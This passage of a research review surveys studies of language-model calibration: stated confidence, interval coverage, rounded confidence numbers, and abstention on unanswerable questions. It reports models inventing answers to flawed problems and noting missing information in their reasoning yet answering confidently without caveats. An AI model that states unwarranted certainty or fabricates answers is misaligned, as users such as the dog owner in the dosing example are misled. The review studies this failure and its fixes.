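*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) identified a bias that could contribute to these rises. The researchers showed models a multiple-choice question with an answer already filled in and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The answer appeared in the model's own part of the conversation in one version and in the user's message in the other. They tested six models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

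When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, they stated on average 18 points more confidence in an answer that appeared as their own. When they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", the average difference was 27 points. The difference varied widely between models. For percentages, it was under 2 points for the larger Llama model and 35 points for the larger Qwen model. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 showed a difference of 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

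The researchers filled in each of the four options in turn, so the models had not chosen these answers, and three out of four were wrong. The bias was therefore a response to where the answer appeared in the conversation, although the wording of the question also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer". A model that simply flattered its user would have shown the opposite bias and trusted the user's answers more.

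The proposed fix is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it, then ask for a confidence level. This requires no retraining. It reduced ECE by an average of 18 points for percentages and 26 points for phrases; in GPT-5.2, the reductions were 9 and 11 points. Models were still overconfident, though. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the totals averaged 198 to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135 to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

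The same experiments also compared post-trained models with base models, which the calibration scores from Humanity's Last Exam did not. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each option, ECE averaged about 39 points in the base models and 61 points in the post-trained versions in their usual chat format. A model that gave 100% every time would score 75. Post-training increased ECE in all six pairs, which fits the theory, but the base models were already poor at stating their confidence.

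This bias might help explain why chatbots raised their estimates after a quiz or a round of debate, when the conversation already contained many of their own answers or arguments. None of these studies tested that link, which would require presenting the whole conversation to the chatbot as someone else's work.

### Results from newer models

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues published *ConfidenceBench*, which tested fifteen models, the newest from early 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that models could not have learned the answers in training. Some required spatial reasoning or exact calculation. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a given day.

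Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score about 0.188, and five of the fifteen models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, had the worst score, 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort. The Brier score also depends on how many answers are right, so the differences between models partly reflect what they could answer.

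The same two leading models look much worse on Humanity's Last Exam. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists scores that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, published in February 2026. The last column below is a simple calculation of the error each model would have had if it had always claimed 100% confidence.

| Model | Correct | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
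|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Gemini's error is close to what it would have been if the model had always claimed to be certain. Claude Opus 4.6 did better by this comparison, but its error was still 46 points on a test where it got about a third of the questions right. A model can thus be underconfident on one test and far too confident on another, as the hard-easy effect would predict.

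The last column also shows that calibration error tends to fall as accuracy rises, even if models get no better at judging their own answers. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists accuracies of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5 on this exam. A model with that accuracy would have a calibration error of about 45 points if it claimed certainty every time, which is lower than the error of any model in the table. A lower calibration error for these newer models would therefore need to be compared with that figure before it could be counted as progress.

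Faulty scoring can also look like overconfidence. If the answer key is wrong, a model can be marked wrong when its certainty was justified. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports that Kimi K2 stated 96% confidence but got only 23% right, and compares this to people who overrate themselves most when they know least. But Kimi K2 got only 6.6% right on HellaSwag, where each question has four options and random guessing would get 25%, so the scoring software probably misread many of its answers.

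### What a requested number measures

All of these experiments require the model to state a probability, which an ordinary answer leaves out. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for a different kind of model built to handle quantities, objects that a stated probability is only more generated text. On this view, a model has learned how people express confidence, not how often it is right.

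Some of the results support the objection. Moving an answer to a different part of the conversation changed the stated confidence by an average of 18 percentage points, although the evidence for the answer was the same. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers in their own test may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or a model's tendency to follow instructions.

Even so, a requested confidence number can show what a model is able to estimate, provided that researchers check whether small changes to the prompt alter the result. On LifeEval, the reasoning models' confidence closely followed the actual probabilities, which would be unlikely if they were only imitating the way people talk. Yoon and colleagues also repeated their comparison using verbal labels instead of numbers, and reasoning models were still better calibrated.

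An experiment that asks a model to estimate its confidence does not show whether the model will express that estimate when nobody asks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates stated probabilities from behaviour such as hedging or refusing, and warns that one cannot substitute for the other. A model might say "60%" when asked but otherwise give the same answer as fact, in which case the experiment would record doubt that users never see.

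These tests would understate the overconfidence of a model that states its answers flatly. If the models studied by Michael and colleagues had done so, and readers had taken every answer as certain, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have been 21 points instead of 9. On the easiest questions, however, taking answers as certain would have been more accurate than relying on the models' stated confidence. GPT-o3 got 98% of its SAT answers right but stated 76% confidence in them.

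## Experiments on numbers: narrow ranges and unsupported digits

Marking answers right or wrong ignores how far off a wrong figure is. Researchers can avoid this by asking for a range. If a model gives many ranges, each with a stated confidence of 90%, about nine in ten should contain the true value. The share that do is called coverage. A model whose 90% ranges have a coverage of 70% is overconfident, because its ranges are too narrow for the stated confidence.

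Ranges make a sharp test because the model chooses its own margin of error. Nobody has to decide what "probably" means, or how close an estimate must be to count as right. (LifeEval, the question set about ages at death, reversed the task: researchers set the margin and the models supplied the probability.)

### Scoring a range

Coverage can mislead on its own. A model could give "between zero and ten billion" as the population of nine towns and "between one and two" for the tenth, and its coverage would be exactly 90%. Researchers therefore also use the Winkler interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972. It adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing:

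score = width + (2/α) × distance from the range to the true value

Here α is the share of misses that the stated certainty allows. A 90% range allows 10%, so α is 0.1 and each unit of distance costs 20 points. For a 99% range, each unit costs 200. The distance is zero if the range contains the true value, and lower scores are better. Suppose the town's true population is 15,000:

| 90% range | Width | Penalty | Score |
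|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 12,000 | 2,000 | 20 × 3,000 | 62,000 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 0 to 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

The Winkler score rewards an honest range. Raising the top of a 90% range by one person adds 1 point for width but saves 20 points if the true number is above the range, so it is worth doing when the chance of that is more than 5%. The same holds for the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side and is a true 90% range. This makes the Winkler score a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

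### Forecasts by recent models

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 forecasting questions, which they generated from news articles. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the chosen models' training data ended. One question was how large the silver market's supply deficit would be in 2025, and the answer was 117.6 million ounces. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% range.

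No model reached 90% coverage. These are eight of the results:

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Even the best model missed twice as often as it should have, and some questions were fairly easy. One asked how many deaths from the June 2025 Air India crash officials would have confirmed by October, but news reports had largely established the death toll that summer. Questions like this raise coverage, so the shortfall on genuine forecasts may be larger.

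Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.1 by less than a point, and GPT-5.1 had the better interval score. The researchers took logarithms before computing that score, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same whether the answer is 10 or 10 million. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32. If the logarithms are natural, a model could have got the same score with ranges that always contained the answer but had a top about 1,500 times the bottom. Besides ranges that were too narrow, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often gave wide ranges that missed because they were in the wrong place.

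Coverage was lower for larger quantities. When the true value was between 1 and 10, most models had coverage above 80%. When it was above 100,000, most had coverage below 65%, and several were below 50%. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble scaling their ranges to very large quantities. Part of the drop may come from grouping questions by their true values, since the largest values will include many that turned out higher than anyone expected.

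More reasoning usually helped a little. In a version of the test with background text but no search tool, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased coverage from 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 63% to 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1's coverage was 77% at low effort, 78% at medium and 76% at high.

The search tool mainly helped open-weight models such as GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2, which suggests they had lacked information. It helped the leading models less. GPT-5.1's coverage was 76 to 78% with the background text and 74.6% with the search tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did slightly worse with search. Across all models, coverage was about 86% when a model searched once and 65% when it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because harder questions take more searches. That is plausible, but a well-calibrated model would keep its coverage at 90% by giving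 wider ranges on harder questions. The models did widen their ranges when their estimates were further off, but not by enough.

When the researchers left the 90% target out of the prompt, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. People who ask a chatbot for an estimate rarely name a confidence level, so the ranges they get are probably narrower than those in the main test. Without a stated level, there is no exact target to judge a range against, but a reader who took these ranges as nearly certain would be wrong about a third of the time.

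### Ranges that barely widen on request

A model that is asked for more certainty should give a wider range. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges, the models widened them, but the share that contained the true answer fell further below the requested level as that level rose. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme version of this in small, inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses rough estimation problems from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). Models answered 500 of these questions, each with a range between two whole powers of ten.

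Ranges labelled 99% certain contained the answer about 65% of the time on average. The answer key is itself made up of estimates, so a few of the misses may be the key's fault, but GPT-4o-mini's misses were not close calls. Its Winkler scores imply that its 99% ranges, when they missed, were off by about three powers of ten on average, although a few enormous errors could account for much of that. Asking it for more certainty made almost no difference:

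| Requested certainty | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage of ranges from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The researchers got the figures in the last column by asking GPT-4o-mini for a single power of ten and reading the probabilities it gave to the 20 most likely first tokens. They then added up the probabilities of the powers, starting with the most likely, until the total passed the requested level. For example, if the model gives 50% to 10⁵, 25% to 10⁶, 17% to 10⁴, 5% to 10⁷ and 3% to 10³, the first three add up to 92%, so the 90% range runs from 10⁴ to 10⁶. A 99% range needs all five and runs from 10³ to 10⁷.

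GPT-4o-mini's internal confidence was therefore spread over more values than the ranges it wrote. Epstein and colleagues also describe stretching the probabilities to suit a set of practice questions, and it is unclear whether these results include that step. The wider ranges improved the average Winkler score at the 99% level, from 238 to 191, but worsened it at the 90% level, from 28 to 33, because the extra width added more to the score than it removed in penalties for missing the true value.

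*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) gives further evidence that models hold information about how much their own answers vary. It uses a probe, a small program trained to predict the spread of a model's numerical answers over repeated samples from the model's hidden activations. The probe's ranges contained close to the intended share of those samples. The ranges were checked only against the model's own answers, so the result doesn't show whether those answers were near the truth.

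#### Correcting ranges with practice questions

Epstein and colleagues also corrected the ranges from outside the model, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. For 90% ranges, it works as follows:

1. Collect practice questions with known answers and have the model give a 90% range for each.
2. Record how far each true value lies outside its range. If it lies inside, record its distance from the nearer end as a negative number.
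3. Sort these numbers from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, where n is the number of practice questions. With 99 questions, this is the 90th.
4. Widen every new range by that amount at both ends. If the 90th number is two powers of ten, a range from 10⁴ to 10⁶ becomes 10² to 10⁸.

If a new question is of the same kind as the practice questions, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the widened range contains the answer.

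The correction brought coverage close to the requested level for every model in the main test and cut the average Winkler score at the 99% level by 59%. But it needs practice questions that resemble the real ones, which an assistant that answers questions on any subject may not have. It also widens every range by the same amount, so the ranges contain the right answer 90% of the time overall but can be too wide on easy questions and too narrow on hard ones.

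#### Why the ranges might be too narrow

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model's evidence supports a broad spread of possible values, but that each time it answers, the model treats a random slice of that spread as the whole, missing one or both tails (the unlikely values at either end). They call this a "perception tunnel". If the slice holds 65% of the full spread, a request for a 90% range produces one that holds 90% of the slice, or about 59% of the spread. A request for a 99% range produces one that holds about 64%. This matches the way coverage stalled in the tests. If the hypothesis is right, asking the same question many times and pooling the ends of the ranges would recover the missing tails.

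The hypothesis fits the results, but it is a mathematical assumption, not an observation of a model's internals. It also can't explain the whole shortfall. The ranges from GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities should have included more of the tails, yet they contained the answer only 90% of the time when the target was 99%. On those questions, the model's wider spread of guesses was probably still too narrow or in the wrong place.

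### Estimates worth about five records

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 178 questions whose answers have probably never been published. The questions were built from data on American health, company finance and jobs. Each was about an average for a group defined by randomly chosen conditions, such as the mean weight of US adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury falls within a certain range. A model can use general knowledge of the subject to estimate the answer, but is unlikely to have memorised it. The models gave a full probability distribution for each average instead of a single range.

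The researchers compared the models' answers with averages estimated from small random samples of records from the right group. Most models' average errors were at least as large as those of estimates from five records. The reasoning model o4-mini was closer than the five-record estimate on 74% of the health questions, 51% of the finance questions and 37% of the jobs questions. It was closer than the 30-record estimate on 38%, 51% and 9%, respectively.

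Although o4-mini's estimates were modest, when the researchers combined its distribution with the five records, the result beat the records alone on about 70% of questions in each subject.

The models' stated certainty was less reliable. If a model describes its uncertainty with a bell curve, about 80% of true values should lie within 1.3 standard deviations of its central estimate. On the finance questions, even the best models' ranges had to extend to about three standard deviations to include 80% of true values, so their distributions were less than half as wide as they should have been. Renda and colleagues also found that the models were overconfident on the health questions but underconfident on the jobs questions. All the models tended to guess too high. A model's uncertainty predicted its errors well on health questions, but not consistently on finance or jobs questions. Changing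 the prompt, the sampling temperature or the reasoning effort made little difference in o4-mini and GPT-4o, the two models tested this way.

### How people read round and exact numbers

Most answers give a single figure with no range, so readers have to judge its precision from the figure itself. Ulmer and colleagues review linguistic research on how people make this judgment. People treat multiples of five as round, so "a 65% chance of rain" sounds like an estimate, while "52" sounds like a measurement. Saying "50" when the true number is 52 is usually acceptable, but saying "52" when it is 50 can seem misleading. Speakers also choose round numbers to commit themselves to less when they don't know the exact value.

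These habits work between people because a speaker who gives an exact figure normally has a reason for it, such as having looked it up. Readers can't assume this of a language model, which can produce five digits as easily as two. Ulmer and colleagues warn that numerical expressions from machines can imply unwarranted precision, and leave open whether chatbots should round their confidence scores as people do.

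### Why models say 95%

Models round their confidence scores heavily. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 after questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Between 89% and 97% of the scores were multiples of five, depending on the model. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its scores. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68%.

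The confidence scores they gave most often were also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions where it stated 100% confidence, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those where it stated 95%. These accuracy figures may be unreliable, since the paper reports that GPT-5.2 solved only 78% of the school mathematics problems, which looks low for a model of its generation. Strict formatting rules or faulty scoring could have caused some right answers to be marked wrong. The clustering of confidence scores doesn't depend on how the researchers marked the answers.

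Dai and Wang changed the scale to see whether the models would adapt. On a scale from 0 to 73, GPT-5.2 still chose multiples of five 77% of the time. On a scale from 3 to 38, where seven of the 36 options are multiples of five, it chose them 58% of the time. When the lowest allowed score was 60, the models stayed near the top of the scale, and their scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

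A scale from 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100 for every model, and reduced GPT-5.2's expected calibration error from 8 points to 5. The smaller scale has 21 values, the same number as the multiples of five from 0 to 100, so it offers about as much precision as the models were already using.

Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often particular numbers appear in training text. An older study, *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), supports this. It found that percentages in a large collection of training text spike at 50, 95 and 100. The 95s may come partly from the scientific phrase "95% confidence interval". The 100s often express doubt rather than certainty. In a sample of 100 uses, 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

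Simple frequency can't be the full explanation, though. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that post-trained models avoid round numbers when asked to pick a number, but base models don't. The same kind of model can therefore favour round numbers in one task and avoid them in another. Models may learn which kind of number suits each task. People give their confidence in round numbers and think of 17 as more random than 20, while reference books print populations to the last digit. A model that imitated all three would round its confidence scores, avoid round numbers when asked to pick one, and give a population as "12,847".

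### When "87%" and "12,847" are too exact

A rounded confidence score can be more honest than an exact one. A score of 87% implies that the model can distinguish 87% from 86% or 88%. *Mathematics, word problems, common sense, and artificial intelligence* (2023) estimates that an accuracy figure with three digits, such as 87.3%, requires a sample of about a million. Because the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, checking a score given to the nearest whole percentage would take about 10,000 answers, and checking one given to the nearest multiple of five would take about 400. Very few models have shown that they can make such fine distinctions. "87%" is reasonable when it comes from a calculation, such as one based on a life table, but it is usually false precision when it reports the model's own confidence. In that case, "about 85%" or "between 80 and 90%" would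 be more accurate.

For the population figure, "about 12,500" is better than "12,847" because readers will treat it as approximate. But they still can't tell how approximate it is, so the range from 10,000 to 15,000 is the best answer.

A round number can also be badly overconfident, as Gemini's "100" was. A number's roundness indicates how precisely the speaker claims to know something, while calibration concerns whether the claim holds up. Replacing every 95 with 94 or 96 would make a model seem to make finer distinctions without improving its calibration.

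### Digits that nobody asked for

Researchers have measured the width of the ranges models give when asked, using thousands of questions. They have much less evidence about the exact figures, dates and citations that models include in ordinary answers without being asked. These are harder to study because a researcher needs to know both whether a digit is right and what evidence the model had for it, or at least whether the model could produce the same digit reliably.

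*One Size Fits None* (2026) examined investment advice in a setting close to ordinary conversation, where nobody had told the models how precise the percentages should be. Without web search, 89 to 100% of the recommended allocations were multiples of five. With web search, the share fell to between 63 and 69% for the GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for GPT-4o. So models don't add needless digits in every setting. The finer percentages after a search might reflect better information, or they might copy the style of the pages the model had read. The digits also can't be checked against a true value, because an allocation is a recommendation.

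Models sometimes add a range without being asked for one. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, its answer was about 4.76 million, with a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. One example can't show how often this happens or how often such ranges contain the true value.

Many tests would miss false precision even if it were common. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) uses a grading prompt that accepts an exact date, a year or a decade as equivalent if it is consistent with the reference answer. This is fair to a model that can only identify the decade. But if the reference answer is a year, a model can add an invented day and month and still get full marks. The grader is also told to ignore inaccurate details that don't bear on the question. Huang and colleagues score such unsupported detail separately.

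*MUCH* (2025), a multilingual set of model answers with labels for false claims, has stricter rules. For quantities such as populations and areas, a figure within 10% of the truth counts as true if the answer includes "around" or a similar word, and as false if it doesn't. If the town really had 12,300 people, "12,847" would be false and "around 12,847" would be true. Counting the claims that fail only because they lack such a word would directly measure unsupported exactness. The rule is rough, though, because "around 12,847" is odd wording and probably still suggests a count. The models' instructions to be "very concise and precise" may also have discouraged them from using such words.

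The Columbia Journalism Review's test of chatbots is some of the more relevant evidence on dates and citations. But it required chatbots to give details such as an article's headline, publisher and date, so it can't show how often they would add a date or source without being asked. ChatGPT's 67% error rate also doesn't distinguish answers that named the wrong article from answers that found the right one but gave too exact a date.

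## Experiments with unanswerable questions: admitting a gap and answering anyway

To be sure that a model lacks the evidence for an answer, researchers can ask a question that nobody could answer from the information provided. They then check whether the model abstains by saying "I don't know", asking for the missing fact or pointing out the flaw in the question.

Some unanswerable questions are ordinary problems with a necessary premise removed, such as a puzzle about a sliding ladder that no longer gives the ladder's length. Others ask about something invented, such as a fictional organ, or something nobody can know yet, such as the host of the 2050 Olympics. Any definite answer to these questions claims more than the evidence allows, so a single reply can reveal unwarranted confidence. On factual tests like SimpleQA, by contrast, a model can guess the right answer by luck.

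Researchers usually mix in answerable questions, often the same problems with the premise intact. Otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Three failures that can produce the same answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The right dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned. A model that replies "50 mg" has assumed a weight of 10 kg, and it could have reached that answer in several ways.

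| Failure | The model's working | The answer the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed gap | Never mentions the weight | "Give her 50 mg." |
| Dropped doubt | "The weight isn't given. Perhaps 10 kg?" | "Give her 50 mg." |
| Acknowledge-then-answer | May or may not mention the weight | "You haven't told me her weight. Give her 50 mg." |

Readers who cannot see a model's reasoning cannot tell whether it missed a gap in its information or detected the gap and left that out of the answer. The first failure requires teaching the model to detect the gap, while the second requires getting what it has already detected into the answer. When a model admits the gap and then answers anyway, the owner at least has a chance to catch the problem, though the dose is no better supported.

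### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. They cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear requests. For mathematics and science, Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from existing tests and deleted everything before the final question, so one item became "How many bolts in total does it take?" They tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

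The best model on average, Qwen2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, and GPT-4o abstained on 69%. Results varied widely by dataset, from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions without the patient's details. Size made little difference. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on 66%, 64% and 68%. Most models rarely abstained when a question had an answer.

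Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers had built them from, so differences in size or pretraining cannot explain the gap in their results.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| Its reasoning version (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
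| Its reasoning version (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Abstention fell by an average of 24 percentage points. It fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on. When the researchers let s1.1 work for longer, its accuracy rose, but abstention stayed flat or dropped.

The test procedure may have contributed to the drop. The researchers cut off each model's working after about 4,000 tokens and then added a "Final Answer" heading, which encourages an answer. In the bolts example, the working stops mid-sentence. But on two of the mathematics sets, the DeepSeek model usually finished well before the limit, often within 512 tokens, and still abstained less than the model it came from. Interruption therefore doesn't fully explain the drop, though the heading could still have contributed.

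Results for other models in the study suggest that the size of the drop depends on how developers train the model. The developers of Tülu 3 released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. The 70-billion-parameter version abstained on 57% of unanswerable questions after training on examples, 67% after training on preferences, and 66% after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. The 8-billion-parameter version abstained on 43%, 53% and 51%. The final decline is consistent with right-or-wrong rewards encouraging guessing, but it is only one or two percentage points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 66%, close to GPT-4o, and raising its reasoning effort had no consistent effect.

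The drop is compatible with the finding by Yoon and colleagues that reasoning models state better-calibrated confidence. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence level every time, while AbstentionBench left it to the model to express doubt.

AbstentionBench cannot show how often models admit a gap and then answer anyway. The judge's instructions count a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty or adds enough caveats, and for outdated information they allow an approximate answer with a disclaimer. A reply such as "I have no census data. The population is 12,847" could therefore count as an abstention. The scores mainly reflect cases where the model missed the gap or dropped its doubts, and some replies counted as successes may have been failures in which the model admitted a gap and answered anyway.

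### Doubt in the working, certainty in the answer

The published examples from s1.1 show how a model can express doubt in its working but leave it out of the final answer. On the ladder problem, the model noted several times that the ladder's length was missing. It tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, then worked backwards from one of the multiple-choice options to find a length that would fit. It also noted that the resulting speed would be very high, but answered 6√2 metres per second with no caveat. On the bolts question, the model referred in its working to an earlier conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge that had never taken place, and answered 1,000,000.

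To see how common such doubts were, Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the model's reasoning as well as its answer. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty, but some were on questions that the model could answer. Because s1.1 was trained to write "Wait" and question itself, a doubt in its reasoning is weak evidence that it has identified a real gap.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, three from DeepSeek's R1-Distill series and two from Qwen3. Their main test used competition mathematics problems with a deliberate flaw, such as a missing number or an impossible condition. The prompt told the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information.

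Even with that instruction, the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the flawed problems and made up an answer to 17% to 28%. On the rest, they reached the 10,000-token limit before finishing, often after returning repeatedly to the same missing detail. On a set of easier word problems, most models nearly always finished, and the share of made-up answers ranged from 17% to 53%.

The researchers then checked whether the models had detected the flaw in the cases where they failed to abstain. They interrupted the reasoning at natural breaks, such as the word "wait", and asked for an immediate answer. When interrupted, the model could correctly say "I don't know" in more than half of the cases where it never finished, and in a smaller but notable share of those where it made up an answer. When the researchers asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often identified the actual flaw.

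These interruptions probably overstate what the models had already detected. A long piece of working gives a model many chances to produce "I don't know", and a request to explain why a problem is unanswerable reveals that it is, so the model might find the flaw only because of the request.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test without such leading questions. They trained a probe to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using only a model's hidden activations. By the end of a model's working, the probe was right more than 80% of the time for most models, compared with 50% for guessing. It also worked well on the easier word problems, which came from a different source, so it had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. The activations therefore contain information about the flaw, but the result doesn't show that the model uses it when writing the answer.

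"Err knowingly" is still too strong a description. When interrupted, models wrote "I don't know" less often, and gave the phrase lower probability, in cases that later failed than in those that ended in abstention. The doubt was often present but weaker, so some of these failures may fall between missing the gap entirely and recognizing it but answering anyway.

*VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) describes similar behaviour in models that answer questions about pictures. Its test has 300 images of impossible or fictional things, each with five questions, such as what a robotic horse consumes to keep its machinery running. In early trials, the models often recognised in their reasoning that a question had no answer and then confidently gave one. This observation is preliminary, since the paper reports no count. In response, the researchers told the models to write the number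 5 whenever a question was unanswerable.

The format of the question then had a large effect. On pictures of well-known fictional characters, GPT-4.1 abstained on 14% of questions when it had four answers to choose from and 79% when it had none. For GPT-4o, the figures were 57% and 89%. The higher figures may be inflated, because the published prompt still asked for an option number when there were no options, and the only number it mentioned was 5, which meant abstaining. It is also debatable whether some of the questions are unanswerable. "How does Zeus generate electricity?" has an answer in Greek myth, even if it has none in physics.

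VisionTrap also required a one-line justification with each answer. In some cases a model answered the question but wrote in its justification that "the premise of the question is nonsensical", which comes close to acknowledge-then-answer in the strict sense.

### What a reminder and an early exit changed

A timely reminder might help a model that has registered a gap but does not act on it. Liu and colleagues built a system that runs their probe after each segment of the model's reasoning. When the probe's estimate that the problem is unanswerable passes a threshold, the system inserts a warning that the question may lack information, with an instruction to stop and write "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on anything missing. The system can also end the reasoning early and move straight to the answer.

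The table shows the results on 284 flawed competition problems, before and after the intervention.

| Model | Abstained | Made up an answer | Never finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 28% → 16% | 55% → 23% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 25% → 15% | 54% → 11% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 25% → 16% | 38% → 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 17% → 12% | 36% → 12% |
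| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 18% → 10% | 28% → 12% |

Accuracy on answerable problems changed by no more than 2.5 points. In most abstentions, the models also explained the flaw correctly, so they were not just repeating the words they had been told to use.

Much of the gain came from cases that had previously never finished, which wasted time but didn't produce a false claim. Made-up answers fell less and remained common on the easier word problems, where R1-Distill-Llama-8B still invented answers to 41% of the questions, down from 53%.

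Liu and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. With the early exit but no instruction, made-up answers on the competition problems rose from 17% to 30% for Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 35% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Cutting the working short stopped these models from repeating the same reasoning, but it often led them to guess. With the instruction but no early exit, Qwen3-8B abstained on 74% of the flawed problems, almost as many as with the full system.

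The probe was also a better trigger than the model's own words. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B abstained on 74% of the problems when the probe triggered the inserted instruction, compared with 42% when the software waited for the model to write "I don't know" at a break in its reasoning. This supports the view that the activations carry information that the model's text leaves out. But the instruction is a forceful hint that something may be wrong with the question, so the improvement shows how well the models respond to a hint, not that they had already reached the same conclusion.

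### A current model on medical questions

Those experiments used models from 2024 and 2025. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, on 1,373 medical exam questions in late September 2026. Each question had six options, including "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". "I don't know" was the right choice for 162 questions, including 100 about a fictional organ and others with defects such as a reference to a missing image.

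With medium reasoning, GPT-6 Sol was right on 94.6% of the questions that had a normal medical answer, but it chose "I don't know" on only 8.6% of the 162 questions where that was correct. The table shows what it chose on those 162 questions, both with medium reasoning and when the researchers switched its reasoning off.

| Choice on the 162 unanswerable questions | Medium reasoning | No reasoning |
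|---|---|---|
| A medical answer | 118 | 92 |
| "None of the above" | 30 | 63 |
| "I don't know or cannot answer" | 14 | 7 |

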